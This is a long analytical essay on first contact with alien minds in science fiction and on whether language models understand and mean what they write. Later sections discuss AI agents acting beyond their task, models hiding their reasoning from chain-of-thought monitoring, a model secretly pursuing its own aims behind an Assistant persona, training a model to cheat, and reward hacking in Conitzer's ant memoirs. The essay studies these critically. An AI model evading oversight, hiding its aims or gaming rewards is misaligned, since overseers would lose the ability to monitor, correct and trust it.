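Simons accepts that we can't assume we would know what to ask an alien, but he thinks Lem goes too far in suggesting that contact is bound to fail. He compares contact with the early study of electromagnetism. When Ørsted announced that an electric current moves a compass needle, most researchers had no concepts for describing the effect in general terms. Faraday and Ampère did many experiments without a theory to test, and the concepts came out of that work. Simons concludes that people might build a common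 framework with an alien in a similar way, though they might not succeed.

The comparison also shows that the scientists' failure depends on Lem's stipulation that the ocean never responds in the same way twice. Ørsted's needle moved every time, so other people could repeat the experiment and vary it, but no method of inquiry could cope with a subject that never repeats a response. The stipulation is also odd for something alive, since a creature that reacted to its surroundings at random would not survive for long. Even Lem's ocean has some regularities that a more hopeful scientist could have started from. It keeps the planet in a stable orbit around two suns, and the visitors stop returning after the scientists beam a recording of Kelvin's brain activity into it.

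The scientists' failure to decode the message in *His Master's Voice* is harder to dismiss. The neutrino pattern repeats perfectly, but they have nobody to question about it, much as if Quine's linguist had only a recording of the unknown language and no speaker to ask.

### Chiang and the path of light

In Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life" (1998), the linguist Louise Banks learns the language of the heptapods, aliens with seven limbs and seven eyes. She begins much as Quine's linguist would, by pointing at things and acting out verbs. The physicists working with her have less success. The heptapods don't respond to most human physics, even simple mechanics, but they recognise Fermat's principle at once.

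Pierre de Fermat proposed in the seventeenth century that light travelling between two points takes the path that needs the least time. (Strictly, a small change to the path must make almost no difference to the time, and occasionally the actual path is the slowest of its neighbours.) Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above a pool, and a coin lies 4 metres below the surface and 7 metres to one side. Light covers about 0.3 metres per nanosecond in air and 0.225 in water. If it enters the water *x* metres along from the lamp, the journey takes

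T(x) = √(3² + x²) / 0.3 + √(4² + (7 − x)²) / 0.225 nanoseconds.

| Where the light enters the water | Distance in air | Distance in water | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m along (the straight line) | 4.24 m | 5.66 m | 39.3 ns |
| 4 m along | 5.00 m | 5.00 m | 38.9 ns |
| 5 m along | 5.83 m | 4.47 m | 39.3 ns |
| 7 m along (directly above the coin) | 7.62 m | 4.00 m | 43.2 ns |

The light enters 4 metres along. The straight line is shorter, but more of it is in water, where light is slower.

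Physics students usually learn a different explanation, in which light reaches the surface, slows down and therefore bends. Under Snell's law, the sine of the light's angle from the vertical in air, divided by the sine of its angle in water, equals the ratio of the two speeds. On the quickest path the sines are 4/5 and 3/5, so their ratio is 4/3, which is also the ratio of the speeds, 0.3 to 0.225. The ratios match because setting the rate of change of T(x) to zero to find its minimum gives Snell's law.

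So the two descriptions always agree. But the one most people learn goes from cause to effect, while Fermat's starts with both ends of the journey, as if the destination had to be fixed before the light set off. Chiang's heptapods find the second kind of description natural. They find quantities that make sense only over a stretch of time elementary, and speed at an instant difficult. In their writing, a single stroke can run through several clauses, so the writer must likewise know the whole sentence before beginning it. As Louise learns to think in this writing, she starts to remember her own future, including the death of a daughter she has not yet had.

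The first half of Chiang's argument is convincing. Two species could make exactly the same predictions about light but disagree about which ideas are simple, so shared physics doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Chiang's heptapods are also an exception to Minsky's claim that any intelligent creature needs the concept of a cause. Minsky's reason is that a creature needs the concept to choose what to do, but a heptapod already knows what it will do.

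The second half is much easier to deny. Human physicists routinely use least-time calculations without foreseeing anything. The example above required no foresight, because we chose the coin's position when we set the problem. Since the two descriptions are equivalent, a mind that prefers one learns nothing more about the future than a mind that prefers the other. Chiang has to stipulate foreknowledge separately, along with a very strong version of Whorf's view that language shapes thought.

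### A fluent alien without consciousness

In Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006), a human crew approaches a huge alien object that calls itself Rorschach. It greets them in idiomatic English learned from human radio traffic. The ship's linguist talks to it at length before deciding that it does not understand what either of them is saying, and the crew compare it to Searle's Chinese Room. The creatures they later find inside are much more intelligent than people, but the crew conclude that they are not conscious.

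Watts took his title from blindsight, a real condition in which some people with damage to the visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to objects there far more accurately than chance. He extends this to aliens that perceive, plan and talk with no experience at all. He also gives them a reason to be hostile. Human speech is full of remarks about the speaker's own feelings, which are useless to a listener that has none. The aliens would waste effort decoding these remarks, so they may take human broadcasts for an attack.

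People with blindsight are weak evidence that a mind could be highly intelligent without being conscious. They generally have to be coaxed into guessing and seldom act on what they can't consciously see, whereas Watts's aliens outmanoeuvre a crew of experts. A reader can also accept that the aliens lack consciousness but still hold that they understand. Rorschach uses English to delay and mislead the crew, which it could hardly do so well without keeping track of what they expect. By Dennett's standard, it understands them well. Like a human thinking about a bat, it may lack only the knowledge of what the other's experience is like.

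### A language without lies

The aliens in China Miéville's *Embassytown* (2011), whom the human colonists call Hosts, speak with two mouths at once. They recognize speech only if a single mind is behind both voices, so even a computer's perfect imitation is noise to them. The colonists therefore raise pairs of clones who think so alike that they can speak to the Hosts together.

The Hosts' words come directly from what the speaker believes, rather than standing for things as signs do, and the Hosts can't lie. They hold festivals where they try to, as a sort of extreme sport. To compare something with an event that has never happened, they must first stage the event. As a child, the narrator, Avice, acted out a strange and painful scene involving a meal, and the Hosts have used her as a simile ever since. Later, the voice of a new pair of speakers, who are not clones, acts on the Hosts like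 a drug, and Host society collapses. Some Hosts recover by learning to say, falsely, that they *are* the girl who ate the meal, rather than that they are like her. Once they can say this, their words have become signs that stand for things.

Miéville's stipulation is doubtful because the Hosts built cities, which takes planning. A builder has to think about a house that doesn't exist yet, and about what would happen if the roof were heavier. It is hard to see how the Hosts could do this if they can think only what they can say, and can say only what they take to be true. They might be able to think about possibilities without being able to speak of them, but then their language is less strange than it seemed.

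A weaker version of the idea, in which the aliens never say anything they don't believe, is coherent. It would also make an interpreter's job easier, because Lewis had to assume that Karl mostly tries to tell the truth, and a Host would always satisfy that assumption. The colonists' first difficulty was that each of them had only one mouth.

### A slow message to fast minds

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes humans the superior intelligence. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits. People notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the pattern nearly repeats every 512 groups, so they lay it out as a grid. Their best theory is that the grid is a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another.

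Ten years later, a second grid shows that some of the objects have moved slightly. A third lets physicists correct their theory of how the objects move, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predict. After thousands of years of these grids, humans realise that creatures in the picture are waving tentacles to try to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that the senders are not very bright and that the human universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. The humans pretend to be stupid, study the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' version of the internet and secretly have tiny machines built in the outside world. All this takes three days for the senders but half a billion years for the humans, who therefore live about 60 billion times faster.

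The humans represent an AI, and the senders represent us. Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein was far from using his evidence efficiently. In principle, each new bit can be expected to rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, so a few million bits could single out one theory from an enormous number.

But Yudkowsky also notes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. The grids show moving objects, so it is reasonable that the humans can learn from them how objects move. The grids contain much less information about what the senders want or what would persuade them, and the story covers these questions much faster, with experts who "begin to guess at the aliens' psychology". The guesses become believable only once the humans can send signals back and watch the reactions. By then they have more than the original message to work from, and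 millions of years to think about the exchange.

One side in this conversation also understands the other almost completely, while the second side believes it is still teaching the first simple nouns. One species may therefore be able to understand another without being understood in return.

### Three species that understand each other

Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) partly to illustrate his views about the nature of morality. A human ship meets two alien ships at an exploding star. The first alien ship sends an enormous archive of its civilisation, and a program compares it with human records to produce a rough translation within minutes. Two consecutive lines read "YOU HAVE NOT KICKED US" and "THEREFORE YOU EAT BABIES".

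In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the crew learn that the translation is nearly right. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of offspring each, kept them in a common pen and could not feed them all. Tribes that ate most of the young did better, and they punished any parent who tried to spare a child. Loyalty and honour later developed from the same emotions, so the aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". The children can talk, and they beg for their lives. The ship's guardian of sanity says "I don't believe that's how it works" when someone asks whether the crew could convince these "Babyeaters" that they are wrong.

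The Babyeaters instead try to convince the humans, arguing that eating most of one's children speeds up evolution and so should appeal to any species. But they were eating children long before they had heard of evolution, and a crew member points out that they could speed it up further by having thousands of children each, which they have never done.

The third species, the Super Happy People, have abolished their own suffering and can't bear anyone else's. They propose a compromise in which the Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious, and the other two species would join in to compensate them. Humans would give up pain, embarrassment and unhappy love affairs, and the Super Happy People would acquire a sense of humour. Yudkowsky wrote one ending in which humanity is changed and another in which the crew prevent the change by blowing up a star, killing fifteen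 billion people.

Some readers deny that the three species understand each other. In the comments on *The Super Happy People*, one reader argues that the aliens' surprise at human reluctance is evidence that they don't understand humans well enough to be trusted to alter them. That is fair, since the aliens' first message assumed that women enjoy childbirth. The Babyeaters are a clearer case of understanding without agreement. The crew know what the Babyeaters do, how the practice evolved and what it means to them, and some of the crew want to go to war because of what they know. Better translation would not settle the disagreement. The story of the pebble-sorters also separates understanding from agreement, but here the disagreement leads to deaths.

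*In Praise of Baby-Eating*, by Watts, who also wrote *Blindsight*, notes that the crew find it harder than one might expect to say why eating babies is wrong. They have the same trouble that Eklund's realist has with Bad Guy, because every reason they offer depends on a human idea of what counts as a reason.

### Why some stories end in understanding

| Story | What the two sides share | Time available | Willingness to help | Result |
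|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solaris* | nothing anyone can identify | over a century | unknown | no understanding |
| *His Master's Voice* | perhaps some physics | years | nobody to ask | no translation |
| "Story of Your Life" | physics, sight, sound | months | both sides teach words | a shared language, but not the aliens' purpose |
| *Blindsight* | the need to survive | weeks | none | the alien predicts the humans better than they predict it |
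| *Embassytown* | trade, hearing | generations | both sides | useful talk, then disaster |
| *That Alien Message* | some mathematics | half a billion years | the senders help, the humans hide | one side understands the other |
| *Three Worlds Collide* | science, social life | days | all sides | understanding without agreement |

Time doesn't explain the difference between the optimists and the pessimists, since Lem's scientists learn almost nothing in a century and Yudkowsky's crew learn more in a day. Different senses also matter less than one might expect. Language Log's *Alien Encounter at Penn* (2016) warns that aliens' ways of making and interpreting signals would probably not suit human bodies. This would be a serious practical obstacle, but Miéville's colonists overcome it with clones, and the humans in *That Alien Message* decode pictures of a space they could never visit.

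In every story where people learn a lot, they can test their guesses against regularities in the alien or its message. Problems that humans and aliens share help by suggesting what to guess first. An alien that is willing to communicate lets people test more guesses, which seems especially important for finding out what it wants. Even this may not be enough. Chiang's heptapods teach people their language, then leave without explaining why they came. In Lem's *Fiasco* (1986), where the aliens mostly refuse to answer, the humans try to force a conversation by blowing up a moon, and end up destroying the aliens' civilisation.

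Fiction is probably a biased sample of possible encounters, because most novelists need their characters to interact and so write about aliens who have some reason to. Michael Chorost, a science writer, spent eight years on a novel about intelligent insect colonies, but he made them so alien that he couldn't think why they and humans would want anything from each other, and he was left without a plot. He didn't want to use war or trade, because two species have to be quite similar before they have anything to fight over or sell. *Roadside Picnic* (1972), by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, is an exception. Its aliens stop on Earth, leave some baffling rubbish behind and go, perhaps without noticing that anyone lives there.

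### What a story can show

These stories are not evidence of how often contact would succeed or what real aliens would be like, because the author decides both. Scientists fail to understand Lem's ocean because Lem wrote it that way. When readers complained that the Babyeaters could not have evolved as described, Yudkowsky replied that he had needed baby-eating aliens for the story and worked out an explanation afterwards.

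Csicsery-Ronay (1985), in *The Book is the Alien*, says that Lem "cannot create a truly alien creature", because we always see the planet Solaris through a human observer's language. Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode reply that Lem knew this and wasn't trying to create one. They think he wanted to explore how far people can push against their limits, and that Kelvin does meet the ocean in a way, through bodily feelings such as dread and the sense of being watched. They are probably right about Lem's aim. But a person can feel watched in an empty room, so Kelvin's feelings are evidence about him rather than the ocean. This supports Csicsery-Ronay's other observation, that people project human qualities onto the ocean whenever they try to understand it.

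A story can still show that a set of assumptions is consistent, which is what Cooper asked of a thought experiment. Each detail an author adds is another chance for a contradiction to appear. Chorost took two years to work out how a colony of ordinary-sized insects could pick up a hammer. He decided that the colony grows nerve fibres into the brains of mammals and uses the mammals as hands. However, an author can also ignore a problem. Chorost admits that a brain made of insect larvae would think very slowly, and that he stopped being strict about this because the conversations were holding up the action. A novel that seems coherent may therefore contain a gap that its author has hidden or that nobody has noticed.

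Stories are better at exposing unnoticed assumptions. Each of Chorost's colonies is a large stationary head with dozens of roaming hands, which have their own minds and sometimes disagree with the head. He realised that such a creature's grammar would have to mark whether it was addressing a whole or a part, much as many human languages mark gender. A human visitor has a body like a hand's but talks like a whole, and she is also part of a team. When the colony asks what one of the visitors is, it doesn't understand the answer and attacks. Quine's linguist questioned whether "gavagai" meant a rabbit or a part of one, but she took for granted that her informant was a whole speaker.

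## Whether language models are alien minds that speak human languages

Language models write fluent English, but people disagree about what sort of mind produced it, or whether any mind did. This reverses the problem in most stories about first contact, where people are sure that the aliens have minds but can't read their language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether these systems understand what they read and write. Much of the debate still centers on two thought experiments, about a man with a rulebook and an octopus on a telegraph line.

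### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) replied to researchers who thought some computer programs already understood stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate it say no, although the answer isn't stated in the story. Roger Schank's programs at Yale could give the same answer because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

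In the Chinese Room, Searle imagines running a computer program by hand, using a rulebook to match Chinese symbols. The people outside call the symbols they give him a script, a story and some questions, but to him they are meaningless shapes. He also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, his answers seem equally good in both languages, but he knows the English story is about a hamburger, while in Chinese he knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

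According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system may. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be a part of him, so if he didn't understand Chinese, it couldn't either.

That doesn't follow, because a part can do things that the whole person doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes philosopher David Cole's case of a person whose neurons are each conscious and think only in Chinese. The person might still speak only English. The encyclopedia also mentions that Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. Someone who followed it without knowing chess would not have learned the game, but could still have won.

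Searle's better answer was that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that its replies are good, and whether good replies are enough is the point in dispute. This is fair, but neither the replies nor the man's ignorance shows whether the system understands.

A man who had memorised the room's rulebook could answer questions about fire exits in Chinese but walk past a Chinese sign for one. The robot reply tries to fix this by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can find the exit. Searle replied that he could sit inside the robot instead. Some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he would not know this and would just follow the rules. A defender of the robot can say again that Searle is looking for understanding in the wrong place. If the robot fetches a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese,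 it has connected the word with hamburgers, whatever the man inside knows.

Other critics proposed a program that copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this by opening and closing valves in water pipes, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand a story. Language models are networks of simple units, so they resemble the pipes more than the rulebook in his Chinese room. But the apparent absurdity is weak evidence that the system understands nothing, because a visitor inside an enlarged brain would also see only cells passing chemicals to one another.

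Searle wrote that Martians might have minds although their brains are made of different stuff, and compared this to asking whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. We can test for photosynthesis by measuring what it produces, but his account lacks a comparable test for understanding. He ruled out treating good conversation as proof, and he named no other test that we could give a Martian or a language model.

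### The octopus and the bear

Searle assumed that the replies from the room were perfect. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, doubted that a system could get that far if it had learned from text alone. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and answers A itself.

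This may work for small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O can't help, and A would have discovered the deception if the bear hadn't killed and eaten her first.

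The argument behind the story has three premises.

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers are trying to get across.
2. A system that learns only to predict text receives only the expressions.
3. The expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out the relation.
4. So such a system can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

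Bender and Koller supported the third premise with another example. Suppose a model is trained on every Java program on a public website, but never on what any of them does when it runs. They thought it would be unfair to expect the model to work out a program's output, since nothing in its training data would show how.

This premise is weaker than it looks, because people write down so much about the world. O heard only two islanders chatting, but an octopus that had also read survival manuals could tell A how to tie a sharp stone to a stick, even if it couldn't pick a stick out of a row of objects. Bender and Koller treated matching words to things and giving useful advice about those things as one ability, but a reader can give a good deal of useful advice without being able to match the words to things.

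Bender and Koller also used the emergency to make a prediction about real systems. When they described the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" That was a fair picture of language models at the time, but it no longer is. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, cites a study in which a model passed the Turing test, where a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Current models also operate computers and carry out research projects.

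The success of recent language models doesn't refute the octopus argument, because they no longer learn from text alone. Bender and Koller had said that a system might learn some meaning if its text came with other evidence about what speakers intend. Many later models trained on pictures along with words that describe them. A model that writes a program, runs it and sees the result gets evidence that the Java reader lacked. People's ratings of a model's answers also give evidence of what the askers wanted. The octopus argument therefore barely applies to these systems, though one can still ask how much of each word's meaning such training supplies.

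Searle would not be persuaded by any of this, because pictures and ratings are just more symbols to the man in the room. Anyone who thinks that cameras and feedback make a difference has accepted some version of the robot reply.

Even a little evidence from outside the text may help a great deal in working out what words stand for. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of things, starting from a few matched pairs. If a coconut, a rope and a few other labelled objects sank to the sea floor, O might be able to work out roughly what many other words stood for. It would still need those first few objects, and it would also need to have seen the kinds of things the other words stood for.

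The verdict on O also depends on what counts as meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A model that learned from text has no direct access to reference, but it may have learned part of meaning if meaning includes sense.

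### Whether the outputs mean anything

A word can refer to something that its user knows almost nothing about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a picnic where ants leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke refers to Peano even though he first heard of him by reading that sentence somewhere and his only belief about him is wrong.

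Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This is the externalism that Putnam applied to elms and beeches. A language model also gets the name from text with that history, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that its lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent its words from referring. They leave open whether the words do refer, which depends on whether a model is part of the community of speakers, like Luke, or outside it, like the ants.

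Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what a language model writes has no meaning, because words need the right intentions behind them and models have none. They imagine a woman who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently.

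The intention needn't be conscious. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she means the animal if that concept led her to say "bat". They argue that nothing similar happens in a language model, because it breaks text into fragments that often aren't words and gives "bat" the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. They also point out that it learns to predict the next fragment, and that its output depends partly on chance. They conclude that when a chatbot mentions bats in answer to a question about flying mammals, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means. We get what they call ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and they accept that we can learn a lot this way.

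Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about the numbers is true only of the first step. As text passes through a network's layers, the numbers for each word change with the words around it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that recovered grammar and the roles of words in a sentence from these numbers. Suppose a model has one internal state for animals in caves and another for cricket equipment. If the first state causes it to write "bat", the model comes close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard for an unconscious intention. Researchers can test whether the state has this effect by altering it and seeing whether the sentence changes.

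Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would be identical to one trained on ours. They infer that models are sensitive only to the patterns, not to whether their outputs make sense. But the two Oscars on Earth and Twin Earth were also identical inside and meant different things by "water", and nobody concludes from this that their words were meaningless.

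Their strongest point is that externalism still requires intentions when a speaker borrows a name. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the person they heard it from did. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, the name then refers to the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be very slight, no more than a general one to speak as the community does. They see no clear argument that models can't have this intention, though they have no clear argument that models can.

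A model's outputs could also have meaning without the model intending anything. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a model's sentences get their meaning from human writing in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model, unlike a copier, produces new texts. New names are a particular problem for the comparison. If a model finds an unreported fault in a program, names it and then uses that name to discuss it, no earlier writer can have given the name its reference.

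For most purposes, whether a language model's words refer matters less than it might seem. Luke refers to Peano, but he is not a good person to ask about Peano's work. Likewise, the woman facing a bear with only sticks needed advice from someone who knew about bears. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly objects that externalism doesn't explain what inside a model would let borrowed reference guide its behaviour.

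### An alien mind

People who agree that there is something like a mind behind the words disagree about how much it resembles ours. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *An Alien Mind*, an essay warning that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to make it safe. He gave three reasons for thinking of AI as an alien mind.

AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, which produces a system whose overall behaviour they can't fully describe. They study it by experiment, much as neuroscientists study the brain, and the results sometimes surprise them.

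He also thinks we can't assume that machine intelligence follows human principles, or extends them to new cases as a person would, because it comes from such a different process. He mentions an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned.

The third reason is that people are losing a way to see what the systems are thinking. OpenAI has relied on reading its models' chains of thought. It avoids training this written reasoning directly, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide anything there. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. He adds that models are getting better at controlling their own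 reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He hopes researchers can find ways to make the reasoning easier to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute likewise reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

These are good reasons for caution, but only the second bears directly on whether the mind is alien. Nobody designed human brains either, and people never write down most of what they think. A mind can be hard to interpret and still be much like ours. Even the incident is ambiguous, since people also follow the letter of one rule while ignoring the spirit of the rest.

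### A character learned from human writing

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) also describes AI assistants as "grown" through training, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. To predict human writing well, a model has to produce realistic conversations and stories about people with believable psychology. The paper argues that the model therefore learns to simulate a great many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who chat with the system are dealing with something like a character in a story, which they can understand in roughly human terms.

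Marks and colleagues contrast this with a less comforting possibility, the Shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the underlying model is an agent with its own aims that only plays the Assistant, as an actor plays a part. The model might not be human-like, even though the character would be.

Pachocki objects to relying on a well-behaved character because it may not survive further training. A model that has to achieve very hard objectives can learn to use good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever works. People under pressure to get results do the same, so a model could have a thoroughly human character and still be untrustworthy. This is a serious safety concern, but it is weak evidence that the model has an alien mind.

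Calling a model "human" is misleading. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues that habits such as saying a model "hallucinates" or is "confused" lead researchers to overlook methods with no human counterpart. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare our readiness to find a person behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. They recommend describing each of a model's capacities separately, based on the evidence for it.

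The word "alien" is no better by that standard. It suggests a creature with its own history and purposes, but a model's history is largely ours. Unlike Wittgenstein's lion, a model has our words and no obvious form of life apart from its dealings with people. "Alien" also combines several claims that Pierucci and colleagues separate: that a model has strange abilities, strange goals, ideas that people were unlikely to think of, or concepts that people couldn't have at all. AlphaGo's famous move was of the third kind, and players learned from it.

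Pierucci and colleagues are interested in the last possibility, a form of alien content. They argue that a model's internal states could have more properties than human language has descriptions, since only the descriptions can be put in an endless list. The argument is correct but proves little, because the same is true of the possible positions of a thermostat's needle. They accept that only experiments can show whether a model uses any distinction that people lack.

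### Evidence that would separate the views

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant is a character learned from human writing | People can foresee new behaviour by asking what sort of person would act like this | Their forecasts get worse as models train more on hard tasks |
| Another agent plays the character | Some aim persists whichever character the model plays | Aims change completely with the character |
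| The model uses concepts that humans can't have | Some internal states reliably change its behaviour, but people never learn to tell when they will occur | People learn to recognise every such state they study |

The first row is the easiest to test. Suppose developers train a model to cheat on programming exercises. Someone who thinks of the model as a character would ask what sort of person cheats, and expect it to become less honest in other situations too. If the instructions had asked it to cheat, she would expect little change, since an honest actor can play a thief. She should record her forecast before anyone sees the results, because almost any behaviour can be explained in human terms afterwards. Comparing how accurate these forecasts are for models with more and less training on hard tasks would then test Pachocki's claim that such training wears the character away.

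Human writing includes stories about robots and aliens, so a model that behaves in a cold and inhuman way may be imitating those characters rather than thinking in a truly inhuman way. Researchers could test this by training a model on writing without such stories and seeing whether the behaviour still appears.

The second row requires looking inside the model, since a model that is good at playing roles could keep its own aims from showing in anything it writes. The third is hard to establish because failing to recognise a state doesn't prove that nobody ever could. Pierucci and colleagues suggest separating the task of identifying a state from that of interpreting it. Researchers can locate a state, measure when it is active and change it to see what happens before anyone can say what it represents. A state that passed all these tests but that people still couldn't interpret after long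 study would be the best evidence yet of an alien concept.

Experiments can do less to settle the dispute about meaning. They could show that a model has states that function as intentions, which would undermine Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against it. But they couldn't show whether words need intentions to have meaning, because the two sides could agree about everything inside the machine and still disagree about that. Searle's position is even harder to test this way, because he held that no program could be enough for understanding, whatever the machine said or did.

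## Instructing and questioning a mind that knows more than we do

Even if a machine's words mean exactly what ours do, we may struggle to instruct it once it understands far more than we do. It might have options that we didn't anticipate when we gave it instructions. It might also know things that we can't check, so we would have to take its word for them. Two thought experiments explore these problems, using a story about ants for instruction and one about a diamond for questioning.

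### Humans who serve ants

Nobody can describe an option that no human could think of. To get around this, Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants once had the power to make human beings serve them. He writes seven short memoirs by these humans, assuming that each way of aligning them works as intended, and asks whether the ants should be pleased with it. The humans have to do what the ants want as the ants' own concepts define it, because people likewise hope to keep some control over AI rather than simply trust it to look after them.

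In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters. They do both jobs well and never study anything else. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether it is their business, so they carry on as before. They resemble an AI trained to do particular useful tasks. The ants could ask only for tasks they had concepts for, and they had no concept of medicine.

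The humans in the second memoir are free to act as they like, and they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to ant colonies and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. This is reward hacking, where a system scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In most stories about reward hacking, the designers could have foreseen the outcome, such as a machine turning everything into paperclips. But the ants couldn't have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

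In the next three memoirs, the humans are allowed to study the world freely, but their actions are more restricted. One group learns to identify the fungus that is killing the ants but still only builds bridges and fights predators. An AI might behave like this if it learned from demonstrations, or if people forbade it to act on theories they couldn't understand. Another group is only allowed to give the ants information, like proposed AI systems that would only answer questions. These humans can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infection. A third group is allowed to act, but only in ways that ants recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

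In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred, but the humans may change anything else. They have filled Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The humans stand for an AI that must not change the things we care about most. Conitzer thinks some readers might settle for this arrangement. But the ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, which the humans can never offer them.

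The last memoir is by an engineer at the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, the Council has decided that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. The Council represents an AI that is unsure what people want and tries to learn it from their behaviour. But an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature, and there may be no fact about what it would want. If the Council gave up guessing and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

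### Strange methods and strange results

The argument behind the memoirs runs roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligent AI will have options that people could not have thought of and that human concepts fit badly.
2. People can guide it only by their own concepts, whether they give it instructions or let it learn from their behaviour.
3. If it may use only the options that those concepts fit, people lose much of the benefit of its intelligence.
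4. If it may use other options too, human concepts give it little guidance about which to choose.
5. So people have no completely satisfactory way to instruct it.

Conitzer admits that he may have missed a form of alignment that avoids all these problems. The fourth premise looks too strong, because an option can use a strange method and still have a familiar result. The ants couldn't understand an antifungal drug, but they could recognise a colony with more living ants. They could have told the humans to use any method whose results ants would welcome. This instruction would have allowed the drug, and ruled out the farms if the ants could tell that the humans were supplying the anteaters. It would have been little help with the spaceships, whose results are also unlike anything ants know. The argument is therefore most convincing about options with strange results. When the results are familiar,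 the main difficulty is finding out what they really are.

Conitzer also doubts that most alignment researchers have such a powerful machine in mind. He describes several other possibilities:

- AI might end up only a little beyond the best human experts, so that we could still follow its reasons with time and help.
- It might far surpass us in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, but not in general understanding.
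- It might imitate people very well with only a shallow understanding, and still be dangerous.
- It might not be superintelligent itself but be able to build something that is.
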